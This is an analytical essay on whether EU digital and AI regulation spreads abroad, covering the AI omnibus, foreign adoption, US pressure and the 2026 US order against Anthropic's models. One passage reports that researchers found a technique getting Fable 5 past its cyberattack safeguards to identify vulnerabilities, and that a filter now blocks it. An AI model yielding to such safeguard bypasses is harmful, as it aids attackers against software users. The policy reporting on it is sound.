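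Enforcement may provide better evidence. The AI Office's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*). By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). If a developer changes a model in response and releases the changed model everywhere, that will be a clear example supporting Meyers's forecast.

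### The AI omnibus

The Commission proposed the AI omnibus on 19 November 2025. Parliament and the member states agreed on a text on 7 May 2026, and Parliament approved it on 16 June (Niestadt, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The omnibus entered into force on 27 July (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*), six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply.

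| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Date after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| AI Office's powers to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Bans on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

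The European Parliament and Council of the EU explain in their *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) that standards and national authorities were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. Meyers had warned about the timetable for standards and the complexity of national enforcement. The omnibus also softens the duty to train staff in AI, extends some concessions for small firms to somewhat larger ones, and narrows the definition of a safety component so that fewer systems count as high-risk. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the omnibus gives the AI Office a larger role in enforcement, which should reduce the inconsistency Meyers feared.

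The delay does limited damage to the Act's prospects abroad. The rules on general-purpose models, which Meyers thought most likely to spread, kept their dates. Most of the postponed rules cover uses that companies could have treated differently in Europe anyway. The main exception is AI in manufactured products, where Brookings expected clear effects. Nobody can check that prediction until after August 2028.

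There is more dispute about whether simplification will help Europe's economy. The Bertelsmann Stiftung's *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation*, based on 15 interviews and a workshop with companies, associations and civil society groups, finds practical obstacles in the Act and proposes ways to make it more coherent and legally certain. Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks also had a practical reason to welcome the delay. A bank that builds a compliance system before the standards exist may have to build it again.

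Bruegel's *Deregulating artificial intelligence will not boost EU tech markets* (2026), written in March while the omnibus was still under negotiation, rejects the larger economic claim that looser rules would help Europe's tech sector grow. Europe's share of the world's spending on high-tech research fell from 22 per cent in 2003 to 18 per cent in 2013, well before the GDPR or the AI Act applied. Private investment in AI from 2013 to 2024 came to $471 billion in the United States and about $50 billion in EU countries. China regulates AI companies heavily and changes its rules often, yet its best models were then only about two months behind the American ones.

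The comparison with China shows that strict rules need not prevent a strong AI industry. But Chinese companies have other advantages, including cheaper electricity, so European rules could still be harmful. Bruegel's older figures are more persuasive, because a law can't have caused a decline that began before it existed. Bruegel and the Bertelsmann Stiftung can both be right, because a clearer law may save companies money without making Europe a leader in AI.

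The type of simplification matters for the Brussels effect. Companies should be more willing to adopt a rule worldwide if it is made clearer, because it is then cheaper to follow, but postponing a rule leaves them with nothing definite to adopt.

### Companies outside the EU in 2026

By July 2026 there was some evidence that foreign companies were interested in the AI Act. Hajdari, in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, reported data that the Thomson Reuters Foundation had collected from 2,973 companies worldwide. Of the companies that mentioned the Act in their disclosures about AI governance, 47 per cent were headquartered outside the EU. American companies made up 35 per cent of this foreign group, and one in five American information technology firms in the data mentioned the Act.

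The foundation called this a Brussels effect that was visible but not yet broad. Only 13 per cent of the full sample had a formal framework for governing AI, and 53 per cent of those mentioned the Act, which works out at about 205 companies. Roughly 96 of these, or 3 per cent of the sample, were outside the EU, including about 34 American companies.

Hajdari writes that these foreign companies have no legal obligation to follow the Act, but that can't be true of all of them, because the Act also binds foreign firms that serve the EU market. Some of the 96 may only be describing how they comply within the EU, which would not be a de facto effect.

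*Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, published in The Brussels Times, suggests that companies may find it too complicated and risky to run separate AI governance systems for different markets. That is plausible for a board committee or a written policy, which a company can extend to all its offices at little cost. Checks on individual decisions cost more, and few companies anywhere have them. According to Thomson Reuters, only 12.4 per cent of companies had a policy requiring a person to review individual AI decisions, and 72 per cent did not assess the impact of their AI systems.

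## How other governments respond

Other governments could write rules like the AI Act's into their own law even if few companies chose to apply the Act abroad. In Competition Policy International, Meyers argued that governments copy EU laws mainly because they share the aims, such as fair competition and fundamental rights, and think the laws are well made. EU laws also appeal to other governments because they have to suit very different member states and so reflect any one country's interests less than most national laws do.

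If that is right, foreign governments should be less willing to copy worse laws. Meyers expected this to happen with the EU's digital laws, because the EU had passed over a hundred of them in recent years, many very quickly.

### Meyers's view in 2021 and 2025

Meyers was more hopeful in the summer of 2021, when the DMA was still a draft. In *Can the EU set a global rulebook for Big Tech?*, he thought other countries might well adopt it. Regulators in Australia, Japan, Mexico and India had criticised the large platforms, but few countries had worked out what to do about them, and the Commission had a text ready. He saw both American parties moving towards the European view of Big Tech. The United States was also closer than ever to a federal privacy law, which he took as a sign of the GDPR's influence.

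Meyers set out conditions for other countries to follow the EU. Member states had to stop adding their own rules, such as Germany's. Europeans had to see clear benefits, so that people elsewhere would demand the same. Complying also had to be cheap enough that companies would not prefer to run a different business in each region. The EU had failed on this point before, when it made payment card companies separate parts of their businesses. The change was expensive and did little for competition, and the companies kept a different model in the rest of the world. Meyers also warned that other countries would be less willing to follow the EU if all the gatekeepers turned out to be American.

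In *Reality Bytes*, Meyers (2021) advised the EU and the United States not to prioritise harmonising their rules, since several earlier attempts at co-operation had achieved little.

By January 2025 Congress was deadlocked and the United States still had no federal privacy law. All but one of the seven gatekeepers were American. Meyers still expected EU rules to spread, now because he thought Washington had no rival standard to offer. In 2021 he had expected this because he thought Washington was moving towards the European approach.

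### Which laws governments have copied

The GDPR has the best record of inspiring laws abroad. Crum (2025) names California's 2018 privacy law and Brazil's 2020 law as examples in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, reports in *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (January 2026) that India, Kenya and South Africa also have laws similar to the GDPR.

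But governments also had a trade reason to copy the GDPR, which Meyers leaves out of his explanation. If the Commission decides that a country protects personal data about as well as the EU does, data can flow there freely. ITIF cites a study in which countries with such an "adequacy decision" saw their digital trade rise by up to 14 per cent. Japan already had a privacy law, but it had to accept extra rules for European data to get its decision. A government might copy the GDPR for the trade alone, whatever it thought of the drafting.

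The DMA offers no such reward, so it is a better test of Meyers's explanation. Turkey's draft competition law borrows the terms "gatekeeper" and "core platform service". India has drafted a similar bill, and an Indonesian deputy minister called the DSA and DMA "among the best frameworks". ITIF, which dislikes both laws, lists a dozen or so countries in the Global South that have adopted, proposed or considered laws like the DMA. Many of these are only proposals, but they suggest that some governments admire EU laws for their content.

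Fewer governments have imitated the AI Act. After Trump returned to office, Anda Bologa of the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) in Washington found that only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks, though Peru had passed two AI laws that resembled the EU's. But Canada's bill had already lapsed in January 2025, when the prime minister suspended Parliament.

| Country | What it has done | How close it is to the AI Act |
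|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Law in force since January 2026 | Similar language about risk, but no compulsory outside audit and fines of at most about €21,000 |
| Brazil | Senate passed a bill in late 2024 and sent it to the lower house | Sorts AI by risk, with some high-risk rules weakened after industry objected |
| Canada | Bill lapsed in January 2025 | Similar approach based on risk |
| Peru | Two AI laws | Similar on paper, with doubtful enforcement |
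| Switzerland | Chose targeted changes to existing laws | Rejected the Act's approach |
| Norway | Adopting the Act itself | The same law |

Norway is weak evidence for the Brussels effect, because it belongs to the European Economic Area and has agreed by treaty to adopt most single-market law. South Korea is a more interesting case, because it seems to have adopted the EU's vocabulary without most of the burden. The AI Act allows fines of up to 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, while the Korean maximum is low enough that a large firm could ignore it.

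CEPA suggests that the Act is too complicated to copy, came before international talks had settled much, and makes companies pay for checks before they can sell anything. Crum has another explanation, offered as a forecast because it was too early to count imitators. Apart from its bans and a few duties to inform people, the Act mostly sets up procedures. It requires companies to manage risks and leaves the details to standards, codes and regulators, which a parliament that copied the text would still have to supply itself. Crum therefore expects governments to borrow pieces of the Act, especially the bans, and to learn from one another.

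This is awkward for Meyers, who praised the Act for stating general principles and letting industry work out the technical rules. Flexible wording may help the companies that must comply, but it gives foreign legislators less to copy. The DMA's fixed list of duties and bans is easier to copy into another country's law, which may partly explain why the DMA has attracted more interest.

### The charge of regulatory imperialism

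ITIF thinks governments that copy EU rules often have little choice. It calls the process "regulatory imperialism" because the EU uses access to its market and data to push rules on countries that had no part in writing them. Only two of the 16 adequacy decisions ITIF counted went to countries in the Global South, Argentina and Uruguay. The EU supported Kenya's data protection bill and later presented it as a model, but Kenya had no adequacy decision when ITIF wrote.

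ITIF cites a study that attributes a 9.1 per cent fall in South Africa's gross output between 2013 and 2018 to restrictions on data flows. South Africa's economy grew, though slowly, over those years, so the figure must be an estimate of output lost compared with having no restrictions. A bigger problem is that the GDPR applied only from May 2018, so it can hardly have caused losses that began in 2013.

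ITIF also has a position to defend, since it wants lighter rules for technology and thinks large American platforms greatly benefit poorer countries. Its evidence includes Meta's own estimate that the metaverse, the virtual world the company was building, could be worth almost 2.5 per cent of Indonesia's GDP.

In 2025 Meyers answered an earlier ITIF report, which had presented EU digital laws as protectionist. He wrote in Competition Policy International that the DMA targets American giants, but that American firms would also gain most from the law because the United States has the most start-ups trying to compete with those giants. He added that the Commission's competition department had resisted European industrial strategy before. In 2019, for instance, the Commission blocked the German company Siemens from buying its French rival Alstom.

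That is a fair reply to the charge of protectionism, but it doesn't help Kenya. ITIF reports that Kenya's data protection authority had barely a quarter of the resources it needed. Meyers says EU laws suit countries at different levels of development, but even the poorest member state is several times richer than Kenya. A law that Bulgaria can enforce may be too expensive for Kenya to enforce. ITIF sensibly advises such countries to write their own simpler rules, though its estimate of the damage is poor.

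### American pressure on EU law

Berg told The Telegraph in March 2025 that the Brussels effect works best as soft power, whereas Washington was making "a very serious threat" to shut out European goods unless the EU changed its regulations. He called the threat a direct attack on the EU's sovereignty.

ITIF would reply that the EU also attaches conditions to access to its market, such as through adequacy decisions. But the EU's condition for receiving European data is about how that data is treated, whereas Washington was threatening to restrict European goods in general over rules on digital services. Berg's distinction is easier to defend if it rests on this difference.

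A few days after Trump's inauguration, Meyers (2025) predicted in *Why tech firms should not stoke transatlantic tensions* that the EU would keep its technology laws, because they had broad support in the European Parliament. He was less sure that it would enforce them. The Commission's enforcers are not an independent agency, and the laws leave them enough discretion to back down without admitting it. The Commission had already paused some cases against American firms for a "review".

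By July 2025 Trump was threatening the EU with tariffs of 30 per cent. Meyers gave three reasons why the EU should not offer to change its digital laws in return for a deal.

1. Britain, which had made such concessions, had given up less than it seemed. It renamed its AI Safety Institute and declined to sign a summit declaration in Paris, but kept its tax on digital services.
2. The concessions had bought little. Britain still faced a 10 per cent tariff. Canada withdrew its own digital tax, and Trump threatened it with higher tariffs anyway.
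3. Nobody could be sure that Trump would keep to an agreement.

Meyers thought the EU should reform its laws where they hurt European business, and could present those changes to Trump as concessions. One of his examples was the final code of practice, which was milder than earlier drafts.

The EU and the US reached a deal nine days after he wrote. It set a 15 per cent tariff on most European goods, higher than Britain's, as Meyers had expected. In their joint statement of 21 August 2025, the two sides promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", but the EU did not agree to change the DMA, the DSA or the AI Act. It did promise to address American concerns about the Deforestation Regulation and the carbon border charge, which Berg had discussed as conditions on access to the European market.

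Enforcement is harder to judge. In *Making Enforcement Negotiable?*, a paper for the Italian institute IAI, Küsters (2026) counted official documents about the DMA before and after Trump's inauguration. The total rose by 18 per cent, from 3.44 to 4.05 a month, but formal enforcement decisions fell by 37 per cent, from 1.34 to 0.85 a month. Records of workshops, where rivals and campaigners can question the gatekeepers' compliance, fell from twelve to four.

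The monthly rates imply only about 14 formal decisions in each period, the ten and a half months before the inauguration and the sixteen and a half months after it, so a few more or fewer in either would change the comparison. Küsters says the figures are consistent with political pressure but don't prove it, because the database is incomplete and the Commission had already finished much of the work of naming gatekeepers.

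The Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million in April 2025, three months after Trump took office, so it had not stopped enforcing the law. It also prepared a large fine against Google over its search results but had not issued it by May 2026. Küsters cites reports that commissioners intervened after American diplomatic pressure. If those reports are right, Meyers was correct about where the EU would give way.

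The same thing could happen with AI. Küsters points out that the Commission's AI Office is open to the same political influence. Having one enforcer makes the rules more consistent, but it also gives Washington one place to apply pressure.

### A rival American standard

In January 2025 Meyers thought the United States was unlikely to challenge the EU as a standard-setter, because Congress could not agree on laws and Trump wanted fewer of them. American policy became more active in 2026, but at first not in a way other governments could copy. At a summit in India in February, the American delegation rejected global governance of AI and promoted exports of American systems, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

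In June, Trump signed an executive order that led to a voluntary framework for government reviews of the most advanced models. The administration kept the framework confidential, so foreign parliaments cannot copy it. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish it.

The White House Accord of 29 September was more public. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia had accepted internal controls, independent audits and board oversight, and that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force. The accord remained voluntary, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of its message to the companies as "police yourselves". Reuters reported in December that the companies had until the end of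 the month to hire outside auditors, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027.

Congress may go further. The newsletter Transformer described three major proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by early December, and none would override stronger state laws. California had already passed one in 2025, requiring developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

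Meyers's premise therefore still holds for legislation, since the United States has no federal AI law for others to adopt. But it has weakened. If the six companies apply their new controls and audits company-wide, these will affect the models they sell everywhere, much as Meyers expects the EU's testing rules to do.

### The order against Anthropic

An American order also changed what people outside the United States could use. On 12 June 2026, the US government barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two new models from the American developer Anthropic. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

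The government feared that attackers could bypass the safeguards that stop Fable 5 from helping with cyberattacks. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that less capable models could find the same ones, but the company still trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases. On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and users worldwide regained access the next day.

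Anthropic also promised to give the US government earlier access to its most advanced models, share information about attacks on its safeguards, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. Bove (2026) called the result an uneasy truce in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a transparent process set out in law.

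A week after the ban ended, Meyers wrote as if it were still in force and cited it as the latest reminder of Europe's dependence on foreign technology. He did not connect the ban to the Brussels effect, but it poses a problem for his importer argument. That argument depends on American companies accepting EU rules so they can keep selling in Europe, which they cannot do if their own government forbids it. Washington could use the same power, or threaten to use it, to punish the EU for enforcing its laws.

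Using this threat often would harm American interests. The ban, which was unrelated to EU law, lasted 18 days and cut off American customers too. It also undercut the White House's message in India that allies should buy American AI. Meyers had warned in January 2025 that American coercion would make countries around the world try to reduce their dependence on American technology, especially in cloud computing and AI.

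The new filter is a clearer example of one government's demands spreading through a company than anything the AI Act has yet produced. Anthropic changed its safeguards to address a US government security concern and released the changed product worldwide, so programmers in Paris now have harmless requests blocked more often. The ban also spread to Americans because Anthropic had no practical way to separate its users by nationality, an example of Bradford's condition of non-divisibility.

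### Britain

In July 2025 Meyers expected Britain to pass an AI law eventually. The government had dropped a planned bill that would have made companies hand over large models for official testing, but it had since hinted at "comprehensive" legislation. He took this to mean that the delay was temporary.

Almost a year and a half later, Britain still had no such law. *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published by the Prime Minister's Office on 30 November 2026, announced that Andy Burnham would seek an international agreement on human control of AI, with independent checks and disclosure of risks and incidents. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham wanted international principles to come before a British bill. Meyers was too optimistic about the timing, but he may yet be right about the substance, because these aims resemble parts of the AI Act.

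Britain has some influence over AI without having an AI law. Its AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, according to Anthropic. In other areas, Britain has passed laws that differ from the EU's. Its competition authority decides case by case what a large platform must do, rather than applying a fixed list like the DMA's. Meyers considers Britain's Online Safety Act more onerous than the DSA in many ways. In 2021 he had hoped that Britain and the EU would align their platform rules, because doing so might persuade American law-makers to follow.

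### China

China is the other possible source of a rival standard. In *Digital Empires* (2023), Bradford describes three models of technology regulation: an American one led by the market, a Chinese one led by the state and a European one based on rights. According to Crum, Bradford sees the Chinese model gaining ground, particularly outside democracies, but expects most democracies to choose the European one.

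The CER's papers on the Brussels effect say little about China's AI rules. This gap matters because Meyers's claim that no rival standard exists rests almost entirely on the weakness of American regulation. Crum doubts that the three models are as separate as Bradford suggests, since every government has to balance innovation against safety. At the Paris summit in February 2025, China and all the EU member states supported the declaration on AI that the United States and Britain refused to sign. But Crum thinks the success of the Chinese model DeepSeek made Beijing more confident and less interested in co-operating on regulation.

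Chinese models may matter more to the Brussels effect than Chinese laws. In Anthropic's tests, Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Moonshot has released Kimi models that anyone can download and run on their own computers, and no government can easily switch off a copy someone has already downloaded. Governments worried by the ban on Anthropic's models might find that attractive. The EU would have less influence over a company that gives its models away, because the company would have less European revenue to lose.
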